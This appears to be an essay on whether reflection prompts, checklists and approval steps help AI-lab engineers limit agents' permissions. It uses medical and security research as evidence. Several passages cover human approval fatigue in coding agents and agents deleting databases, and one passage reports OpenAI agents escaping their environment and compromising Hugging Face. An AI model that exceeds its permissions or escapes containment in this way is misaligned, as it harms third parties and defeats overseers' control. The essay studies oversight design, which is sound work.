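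A lab could make the same mistake with a release form. Teams that answer every question carefully may have easier releases and more time, and their agents would probably have caused fewer incidents than other teams' agents even without the form. The lab should compare all releases before and after it introduces the form, including those where people skipped questions. It should also have someone sit in on a few reviews unannounced, since the form will nearly always be complete.

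Adding more items also has drawbacks. *The Great Checklist Debate* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2015) reports that the Norwegian results started a debate about whether hospitals had "checklist fatigue".

### Someone who asks about what you missed

Many mistakes in intensive care are omissions. A patient may keep a catheter in a large vein for days after it stops being useful, because it stays in until someone decides to remove it. Weiss, Moazed and colleagues, in *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care* (2011), tested whether a checklist could prevent such oversights by itself or needed a person to prompt physicians to address it.

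A Chicago hospital had two intensive-care teams that admitted patients on alternate days and used the same daily checklist. For 82 days, a doctor with no patients on the unit joined one team's rounds. If the team failed to discuss one of six items, this "prompter" asked a scripted question, such as how long a catheter had been in place and whether the team wanted to keep it in. The prompter had to speak up on 65% of patient-days, even though the checklist was available.

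Patients on the prompted team typically had these catheters for three days instead of five. Among patients on antibiotics without a confirmed infection, those on the prompted team stopped after two days instead of three. In the prompted group, 14 of 140 patients (10.0%) died in the hospital, compared with 26 of 125 (20.8%) in the other group. Patients who had the checklist but no prompter did no better than patients treated before the hospital introduced it.

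It is hard to believe that a few questions halved deaths. The researchers picked the prompted team at random, but there were only two teams, so any difference between their doctors could have affected the results. In *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration as potential factors* (2012), Weiss, Persell and colleagues estimated that shorter courses of antibiotics accounted for only about 15% of the difference in deaths, and they couldn't explain most of the rest. Weiss, Dibardino and colleagues then compared a prompter with an electronic checklist in *A clinical trial comparing physician prompting with an unprompted automated electronic checklist* (2013). The prompter again reduced antibiotic use, but deaths did not differ significantly.

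The Brazilian CHECKLIST-ICU trial tested a similar idea on a much larger scale. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention with Daily Round Checklists* (2016), randomly assigned 59 intensive-care units to use a daily checklist, set goals on rounds and have someone follow up with the doctors. Another 59 units carried on as usual. In the first group, 32.9% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 34.8% in the second. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate, the difference disappeared (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26).

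That interval is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with anything close to the Chicago result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.34. The program also changed less of the doctors' behavior than its designers had hoped. Six of 20 secondary measures improved, including the use of urinary catheters and staff members' views of teamwork and safety. According to The Hospitalist, only the urinary catheter result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The program might have looked like a success if Cavalcanti and colleagues had only surveyed the staff.

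The Chicago study is therefore much better evidence that a prompter changes routine decisions than that a prompter saves lives. That may be enough for the deployment team. Broad credentials resemble a forgotten catheter, because an agent keeps them until someone decides to take them away. When a colleague asks, "This agent has been able to delete production data for 40 days. Do you want to continue that?", the team has to decide whether to keep the permission. The colleague asks only when the team has overlooked the issue, so the question doesn't become something the team recites by rote.

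### Diagnosis and the limits of thinking again

Checklists work best when people already agree on what to do. Diagnosis is more like engineering judgment, because a doctor has to interpret incomplete evidence, may settle too early on one explanation, and sometimes never learns that it was wrong. The deployment lead has a similar problem when deciding whether three hundred trouble-free test deployments mean that the agent is safe in production.

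The simplest prompt is an instruction to doctors to take more care. In a 2014 experiment, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked about 200 Canadian doctors in training to diagnose written cases. The researchers told some to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45% of the cases right.

Teaching people about bias hasn't done much better. Also in 2014, Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognize and counter certain biases, but they made about as many errors as untrained students. In 2019, O'Sullivan and Schofield tested SLOW, a mnemonic that prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis and consider alternatives. It didn't significantly reduce errors, although doctors felt it had made them more thoughtful.

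Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed a more demanding exercise. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, does the same for each, and ranks all the diagnoses. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient with a cough and fever has pneumonia would have to write down that the chest X-ray is clear, and then consider whether a blood clot in the lung fits the case better.

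The deployment lead could do the same with the belief that the agent is safe. The three hundred clean deployments support it. The lead might also expect a safe agent to leave something alone when it had a chance to delete it, but nobody has tested that. The evidence so far fits the devil's advocate's explanation equally well: the agent had no reason to delete anything during testing. This exercise requires the lead to use the details of the case, whereas a warning to "watch out for overconfidence" doesn't.

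In a 2008 experiment by Mamede, Schmidt and a colleague, 42 doctors in training diagnosed some cases quickly and others with this kind of reflection. Reflection improved their accuracy on complex cases but not on routine ones. In 2010, Mamede and colleagues tested whether reflection could correct a specific bias in 36 doctors in training. Some cases resembled ones the doctors had just seen but had different causes, and the resemblance misled the more experienced doctors. Reflection then improved their diagnoses. The doctors had already diagnosed these cases once, though, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

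Tools for diagnostic reasoning, including checklists and structured reflection, have a small average benefit. In 2022 Staal, Mamede and colleagues pooled experiments on these tools and found that they raised accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29), which would move an average doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The researchers couldn't identify any feature that made some tools work better than others, so it isn't settled whether structured reflection is better than other tools. However, a 2016 review by Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection had the most consistent results. Most of this research tests doctors on written cases, so it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

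The benefit may be small partly because many errors come from gaps in knowledge, as Norman and colleagues argued in a 2017 review. A doctor who has never learned about a disease won't list it as an alternative, however long they reflect, and a doctor who doesn't know that a symptom points away from pneumonia won't put it in the column against.

A hypothetical example shows how this limits the gain. Suppose a doctor gets 60 of 100 cases right at first, and 20 of the 40 errors come from missing knowledge and 20 from overlooking something the doctor knows. If reflection corrects 8 of those oversights but also leads the doctor to abandon 2 correct answers, the score rises only to 66. On easy cases there are fewer oversights to correct but just as many chances to abandon a right answer, which fits the lack of benefit in the 2008 experiment.

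Adding knowledge can reduce bias without extra reflection. In 2020 Mamede and colleagues had trainee doctors practice with the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases. These doctors were less likely to be misled by a disease they had recently encountered when they later diagnosed new cases. The equivalent at an AI lab would be showing engineers how a safe set of permissions differs from a dangerous one that looks much the same.

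If the deployment lead doesn't know that the agent's credentials also give access to the backups, that fact won't appear in the exercise. The lead could fill in every column honestly and become more confident in the wrong answer. But unlike most doctors in these experiments, who had only the written case to work from, the lead can open the permission file or ask the infrastructure team. The exercise should therefore end with the lead writing down which fact would change their mind and where to look it up.

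## Does the effect last once the prompting stops?

Suppose a reflection prompt gets a deployment lead to narrow an agent's credentials. If the effect lasts, the lead should be more likely to do the same for the next agent without being prompted.

The effect can fade in several ways. Engineers may stop reading a question that appears on the release form every week, which is called habituation. Rewording the question may help with this. If the lab removes the question, engineers may go back to what they did before. And if they attended only one premortem or workshop, they may forget it.

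Retention, the share of the effect that remains, is a simple ratio:

retention = difference from the comparison group after the prompt stops ÷ difference while it was running.

At 100%, people have kept up the new behavior without help. At 0%, the prompt worked only while it was there.

### When doctors no longer had to explain themselves

The most useful evidence on what happens after prompting stops comes from research on doctors prescribing antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, which the drugs usually don't help. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from an infectious disease research center, describes a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to receive one or more of three interventions, or none, for 18 months.

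The first intervention made doctors write a justification in the patient's electronic record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for these illnesses. This resembles a release form that makes an engineer explain why an agent needs broad credentials. The second was a monthly email comparing each doctor's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers. In the third, the record system suggested other treatments. The researchers then stopped all three and followed the doctors' prescribing for another 12 months.

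| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended | A year later | Gap from controls when they ended | Gap a year later | Crude retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% | | | |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points | 20% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points | 59% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points | 44% |

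Most of the benefit of written justification disappeared within a year. The gap between the written-justification group and the controls narrowed by 6.5 points, of which 4.1 came from doctors in that group prescribing more and 2.4 from the controls prescribing less. With peer comparison, more of the narrowing came from the controls prescribing less than from doctors in the peer-comparison group prescribing more.

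The retention figures are weak evidence because they are unadjusted. A practice could receive several interventions, so a doctor who got the emails may also have had to write justifications. The 44% figure for suggested alternatives is also hard to interpret, because that intervention hadn't significantly reduced prescribing in the first place and there may have been no effect to retain. When the researchers adjusted for the other interventions and for differences between practices and clinicians, only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the controls.

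Even the 59% is probably too high. In the original trial, the estimated reduction due to the emails was only 5.2 points after adjusting for where practices started, which suggests that about 4.2 points of the 9.4-point gap existed before the emails began. That part of the gap would remain after the emails stopped, whether or not they had changed anyone's habits. Subtracting it from both gaps leaves 1.3 of 5.2 points, or 25%. The same rough correction lowers the figure for written justification from 20% to about 7%.

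The researchers suggested that doctors quickly noticed when the justification prompt disappeared from their screens, whereas peer comparison didn't depend on one. They also thought the comparison emails might have made careful prescribing part of doctors' professional self-image. A pharmacist who wasn't involved in the study offered a different explanation, telling CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and "public shaming works". Either explanation could be true, and the trial provides no way to tell which.

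Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, said in Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) that it might make sense for clinics to keep the interventions permanently, since they were cheap and had worked.

### Other programs that ended

Two later follow-ups found that more of the benefit lasted, though neither tests the question more cleanly. Harrigan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024, *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*) studied 29 practices where doctors attended one teaching session and then received monthly feedback comparing them with their peers. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the program, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. About 52% of the reduction from the doctors' own earlier rate therefore remained.

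Those 14 months had no control group, and the doctors may have been prescribing less by then for other reasons, such as growing public concern about antibiotics. The period also included two Novembers and two Decembers, when doctors prescribe more, but the partial relapse remained after Harrigan and colleagues adjusted for the month. They also found that, for illnesses that rarely need antibiotics, doctors who had received feedback for longer relapsed about as much as the others. If that holds for engineers, a lab can't assume that a few more months of prompting will make reflection a habit.

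In *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2019) followed 14 township hospitals in rural China. Seven had trained their doctors and started monthly meetings to review prescriptions, and the other seven served as controls. At the hospitals with the program, the share of children with colds and similar infections who were given antibiotics fell from 84% to 37% after six months, then rose to 54% by 18 months. At the control hospitals, it stayed at about 76%. After adjustment, the program had reduced prescribing by 49 percentage points at six months and 36 points at 18 months, so about 73% of the six-month effect remained.

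But although the researchers ended their training and supervision after six months, the hospitals kept reviewing prescriptions in their own staff meetings. The 73% therefore reflects what happened when outside support ended but an internal routine continued. The equivalent at a lab would be ending a consultant's visits but keeping agents' permissions as a regular agenda item. In interviews, staff said they thought the review meetings had helped sustain the change and that a lack of supervision might explain the relapse.

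Restarting a program can also help show whether it works, because a second improvement is less likely to be a coincidence. Perez, Loza-Zamora and colleagues (2026) reported on three urgent care centers that sent doctors individual feedback and peer comparisons for 11 months, stopped for 17 months and then began again. Inappropriate prescribing averaged 41.7% before the program, 32.3% during it, 32.6% after it stopped and 24.4% after it restarted.

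On these averages, the effect almost fully persisted after the feedback stopped. The researchers nonetheless describe prescribing as having increased, and the monthly rates varied about twice as much after the program as during it, so a 17-month average could hide a gradual relapse. Prescribing fell after the restart, but Perez and colleagues call the reduction non-significant, and they had no comparison centers. The first period also overlapped with the pandemic, when respiratory visits were atypical.

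Antibiotic prescribing often falls without any intervention. At five hospitals, it was already declining when doctors received personalized reports comparing their prescribing with their peers', and the reports had no additional effect, according to *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*.

Results for other kinds of prescribing are mixed too. The review *Sustainability of healthcare professionals' adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care* covers one trial in which the prompted and unprompted groups prescribed about the same 18 months later, and another in which educational visits had a small, lasting effect. How much of the effect remains after a prompt stops could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to well over half, and nobody has measured it for engineers' safety decisions.

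### What happens when the prompt never stops

Keeping a prompt permanently avoids the relapse but gives people more time to get used to the prompt. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran two experiments on this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In the first, people viewed 260 computer security warnings in a brain scanner each day for a working week. Brain activity and eye movements showed that their attention fell over the week and only partly recovered overnight.

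The second experiment measured what 102 students did when they downloaded and ranked apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. They used an app store that the researchers had secretly built, which listed what each app would be allowed to do before they downloaded it. The students were told to reject any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many dangerous apps.

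At first the students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those who saw different colors, symbols or animations each time still rejected 76%. Students were also more likely to reject a dangerous app after a day or more without warnings. They had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average, so even a few prompts a day can produce a large decline.

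In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. A lab that surveyed its engineers might similarly find that they were as worried about broad credentials as before, even though they were approving them.

Inattention probably accounts for most of the decline in rejections. Students may also have installed a few dangerous apps, seen nothing bad happen and reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But students with the changing warnings had the same chance to learn this, and their rejection rate fell only about a third as much. Changing a prompt's appearance may not work as well for engineers, though. A new color can make someone look at a list of permissions, but an engineer also has to think about what the credentials allow, and animating the release form won't help with that.

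### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents can ask for permission far more often than the app store did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests. Someone who read every request closely could have the same approval rate if only 3% deserved to be refused, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

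Measuring attention requires planting a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look bad. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because people who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth. The 17% is more worrying for a lab, because it means most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they'd had much time to tire, although some may already have had the habit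 of approving from their ordinary work.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference is consistent with people thinking harder about an occasional question on the whole approach than about the fortieth request to run a command, although plans may also need correcting more often. The deployment team would probably do better to discuss the agent's credentials once, when it reviews the plan, than to rely on someone spotting a deletion command among many requests.

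Deciding everything in advance also has drawbacks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules written beforehand blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model, presumably because it is hard to write rules for actions you haven't imagined.

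Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they use agents. How closely people check an agent depends on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and the likely consequences. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue. For example, toolmakers shouldn't assume that an engineer who has approved fifty deployments would be happy to stop being asked.

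Experienced users let Claude Code run without any approvals more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may partly reflect a change in how people supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users also interrupt agents more often. Someone who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong may be supervising it better than someone who approves every step without reading. But stepping in doesn't prevent harm that happens faster than the user can react, such as an agent deleting a database in nine seconds.

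### A year after the workshop

Workshops are too short to become stale, but nothing reminds people of them afterward. In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues examined what effects remained a year after they had given software teams about six hours of security workshops over three months. Each team played a game about security attacks, brainstormed threats to its own product and then held shorter follow-up sessions. The researchers weren't security experts, so the teams had to rely largely on their own knowledge.

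One team worked for a British company of about 50 people that handled sensitive management data. During the program, the team added an automatic check for known security flaws in the third-party software its product relied on. It also began studying common types of vulnerability one at a time, and secretly appointed a "saboteur" to add security defects to the code to test whether reviewers caught them.

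A year later the automatic check was still part of the team's routine, and developers regularly scheduled upgrades in response to it. The study sessions had lapsed because the team had no time to fix the problems they turned up. The saboteur exercise ended after someone accused a colleague of being the saboteur over a genuine mistake.

Another team was a tiny nonprofit that trained young people in software development. It now began new projects by brainstorming threats, and its code review form had a box for security. Soon after the workshops, its manager had said, "We needed to put it into our procedures, not just into our thoughts". The last team, at a multinational company, was already good at security and had made no identifiable changes. After a year, only one of the people the researchers had interviewed there still worked for the company, and the researchers got no reply when they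 asked for another interview.

Building a check into the release process matters for any lab with high staff turnover, because the check remains when people leave and take what they learned in the workshop with them. The monthly review meetings at Wei's hospitals seem similar, since they continued after the researchers stopped visiting.

But Weir and colleagues followed up only two teams and relied on what the team leaders told them. They didn't inspect the code, and they acknowledge that they can't be certain the changes made it more secure. They also had no comparison teams. The British company might have added the same check anyway, because its customers had begun asking tougher questions about security.

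### Courses and exams

Ethics courses last longer than a workshop, but researchers can't easily follow students into the jobs where the lessons would matter. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who had taken a semester-long technology ethics course with 315 others at the same university. The course included role-plays in which students had to make decisions about a product while knowing little about its effects.

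The researchers first described products without pointing out any ethical problem, because asking about ethics can make people think about it. Students who had taken the course were more aware of the possible harms and said they would be more likely to seek out different perspectives.

These students had chosen the course, and only about half of the 132 enrolled took part in the study, so they may already have cared more about ethics. Foster-Hanson and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause. They also point out that students typically don't yet make many decisions about real products. The study therefore can't show whether someone who spots a harm in a classroom exercise would still spot it three years later at work, under a release deadline.

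The best evidence that teaching can have a lasting effect on conduct comes from finance. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter studied a licensing exam for American investment advisers. In 2010 the exam's designers reduced the share of questions about rules and ethics in favor of technical ones. The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions. Those who had passed the earlier version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later, and more likely to leave firms that had a scandal.

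These outcomes were recorded in people's real jobs, often years after the exam. No study of reflection prompts for engineers has measured such outcomes. The researchers also found signs that the exam had changed what advisers considered acceptable, beyond teaching them particular rules. However, the exams were not randomly assigned, so advisers who qualified before 2010 could have differed from later ones in ways the comparison missed.

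The result also applies more directly to a qualification than to a prompt. Advisers had to study and pass a test before they could do the job, and much of the material covered rules they would keep using. An hour-long premortem requires much less effort. A lab that wanted something closer to the exam could require engineers to pass a practical test on permissions before they can issue credentials to agents.

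### A trial in which the prompt goes away

A lab that wants to know whether a prompt has a lasting effect on its engineers would have to give the prompt to some teams, then take it away and keep measuring. It should randomly assign whole teams rather than individual engineers, because colleagues talk and copy each other's files. For six months, half of the teams would answer a question such as "What is the worst thing this agent could do with these permissions?" in every design document (the plan engineers write before building something). The other teams would write their documents as usual.

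Someone would then delete the team's name and its answer to the question from every document, so the graders couldn't tell which teams had received the prompt. The graders would score each document for one outcome the researchers had defined in advance, such as whether the plan removes a permission the agent doesn't need or requires human approval for destructive commands. After six months the question would disappear from the template, and the graders would score another six months of documents the same way. The researchers shouldn't send the teams a survey about safety in between, since that would be another prompt.

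Suppose 20% of documents normally contain a safety change and the lab wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. These figures are invented, but the calculation is standard. The number of documents needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, which limits how often the trial would find a difference if the prompt did nothing. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the effect size, so small effects require far more documents.

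This assumes that every document is independent of the others. In practice, documents from one team resemble each other because the same lead approves them and people start from the same template. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. At 0, two documents from the same team are no more alike than two from different teams, and at 1, a team's documents all get the same score. At 0.1, a tenth of the variation lies between teams. If each team contributes 10 documents, the lab has to multiply the sample by what statisticians call the design effect:

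1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

The trial now needs about 551 documents in each arm. At 10 per team, that comes to 56 teams per arm, or 112 altogether. Collecting more documents from each team reduces the number of teams needed, but only to a limit. With 50 documents per team, the lab would still need 35 teams per arm. When documents from the same team resemble each other this much, the lab would need at least about 29 teams per arm, however many documents it collected from each.

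A prompt with a larger effect would be much easier to test. In the password experiments, an explicit instruction raised the share of freelancers who protected passwords from about 20% to about 60%. By the same formula, detecting even a rise from 20% to 50% would take only about 7 teams per arm, though the formula is unreliable for so few teams and a careful lab would use more. The large trial is meant for open questions, which probably have smaller effects.

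Retention is harder to measure than the original effect. If half of the 10-point improvement lasted, the lab would have to distinguish 20% from 25%, which would take about 208 teams per arm. With 56 teams per arm, the margin of error would be nearly 7 points, so a true difference of 5 points could easily look like zero or like full retention. The lab could narrow this margin by also scoring documents that each team wrote before the trial. This would correct for existing differences between teams, which seem to have inflated the apparent lasting effect of the antibiotic emails.

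The lab should also let some of the prompted teams, chosen at random, keep the question for the second six months. Suppose the share of documents with a safety change fell from 30% to 22% after the question was removed. Removing it might have caused the drop, or the teams might have grown so used to the question that the share would have fallen anyway. The antibiotic trial can't separate these explanations, because all the practices lost their prompts when the trial ended. Teams that kept the question would show how much of the decline was due to habituation, though adding this group would require still more teams.

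Shared templates could distort the comparison. If the prompt led one team to remove deletion rights from the company's standard credentials, the unprompted teams' agents would become safer too. The difference between the groups would shrink even though the prompt had helped both, so the study would underestimate its effect. The researchers should therefore record who changed each template and why.

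## What keeps engineers at AI labs from acting on what they notice?

A lab could run that trial perfectly and still find no effect, because its engineers might have noticed the risk before anyone asked. The most serious objection to reflection prompts is that many engineers already see the problem but lack the power, time or job security to act on it.

The deployment team engineer who wrote "the agent deleted the database" may have known for a month that the credentials were too broad. Asking about the credentials again won't shorten the infrastructure team's three-week queue.

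### Concerns that engineers found by themselves

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers, and interviewed 21 of them, about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. The engineers received no checklist or code of ethics beforehand. Their most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

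One interviewee had to build a feature that rounded GPS coordinates when checking whether a property qualified for insurance. He realized the rounding would wrongly deny some people coverage, and proposed a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A premortem would have added nothing, because he had already noticed the risk, judged it serious and found a remedy.

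The same engineer once reported a problem with safety simulations for construction cranes. After several well-known crane accidents, everyone was anxious to get the simulations right, and a big investigation traced the problem to a data entry error. Widder and colleagues found that engineers could resolve concerns about bugs more easily than concerns about a whole product or business, since fixing a bug usually serves the organization's goals.

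A manager can agree with an engineer's concern and still reject a small fix. Another engineer's manager wanted an app to track employees' locations. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused because the change was too much work.

Engineers with savings or supportive parents found it easier to object. Those who depended on an employer for a visa found it harder, because losing the job could mean leaving the country. Some said a friendly boss made it harder too.

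The survey attracted people who had concerns, so it can't show how common such experiences are. Only one interviewee worked at a big technology company at the time. Engineers at frontier labs are usually better paid and can find other jobs more easily, though many also depend on visas.

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

People who work full time on ethics face similar obstacles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Engineers and product managers generally welcomed responsible AI workers' help, but often resisted advice that might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and resources, and promotions depended on meeting launch dates and improving the company's metrics.

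Those metrics rarely covered ethics. One intern's team had to prove that a safeguard would save the company more money than it cost, which meant predicting harm that hadn't happened. The intern never saw anyone succeed. The company also reorganized so often that he had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them after these changes.

Raising a concern could also be risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company later left. He expected that he would have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he would have had no protection. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea.

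Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews may therefore leave out some of the people who faced the greatest risk from speaking.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI since 2019, but more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave it lower priority than other AI work. Only two included a controlled experiment, so this research is much better at describing obstacles than at testing ways to overcome them.

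The review also weakens the simplest form of the objection. More than 120 papers found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with ethics principles varied. Some engineers lack power, but a prompt that names a remedy can help those who lack knowledge.

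IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers, over half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. 74% said they would build a feature that would restrict certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Some of them may think such surveillance is justified and so wouldn't be acting against their own judgment.

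Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined governance documents and public reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that competition can leave a company's ethical oversight formally in place but with little influence on decisions. This is plausible, but documents can't show what a manager said when an engineer objected. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, spoke to practitioners, but only nine. They described pressure to put speed ahead of ethical reflection.

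### What employees of frontier labs have said in public

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some of the most powerful people in the industry, not only their staff, were saying that they had noticed a risk and couldn't deal with it alone.

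The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on July 28, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) were anonymous, including some at Anthropic, even though the company's chief executive signed. They may have feared their employer's reaction or only wanted to avoid publicity.

Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". A reflection prompt might help engineers internalize the stakes, but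 it could do very little about the race.

Two employees who stayed at Anthropic have publicly agreed with some of this. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, in May 2024, had more to do with resources. Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

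Executives at both companies have also replied to the broader criticism, according to Nolan, by arguing that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although these models can do more harm when they don't. OpenAI responded to the employees' statement by saying that the world may need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", a response Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

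Both companies have also paused some of their work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised another AI company, Hugging Face. In this case, the lab paused only after a breach. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

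### Dismissals and legal protection

Two well-known departures are disputed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after a disagreement over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. In 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, accusing him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the document in question contained nothing sensitive. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sharing a memo about its security with board members. OpenAI said his concerns hadn't led to his dismissal.

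Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in such cases, but the cases can discourage other people regardless. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Gebru's departure as evidence that people from marginalized backgrounds take a risk when they work on AI ethics.

The law protects only some objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that an employee might see a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy, which might not be illegal. California has since passed SB 53, which protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. An engineer worried about one service's database would probably have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

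Those rules vary by lab. xAI, for example, says employees can report breaches of its safety framework anonymously and are protected from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" but finds that the promise has few details.

### Which disagreements can a prompt reach?

Coxon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether the company should be racing to build more powerful AI at all. A question on a release form is unlikely to settle that. In Widder and colleagues' terms, it is a concern about an organization's reason for existing, whereas the concern about the backups is closer to one about a bug.

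Lab employees also don't seem to need a prompt to discuss the largest risks, so one more discussion would probably add little. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, reports that researchers at frontier labs regularly discuss AI systems that improve themselves, and that their superiors encourage these discussions.

A deployment team that keeps its backups out of an agent's reach gives no advantage to rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI can each narrow an agent's credentials without an agreement between them. For everyday design choices like these, an engineer may only need someone to approve an afternoon's work.

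The two kinds of decision affect each other. A race between companies produces deadlines like Thursday's, which leave engineers less time to narrow credentials. An engineer who sets up a test environment decides what an agent can reach from it, and a mistake there could cause the kind of incident that makes a company pause its research. But prompts are much more likely to change the test environment than the company's strategy.

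### What a prompt can do for someone without authority

A prompt can send an engineer's concern to someone with the authority to act on it, even though it can't give the engineer that authority. Suppose the release form includes the question, "Can this agent delete the backups?" If the answer is yes, the form goes to the head of infrastructure, who must either remove the permission or sign their name to accepting the risk. The engineer no longer has to choose between staying quiet and confronting the team lead.

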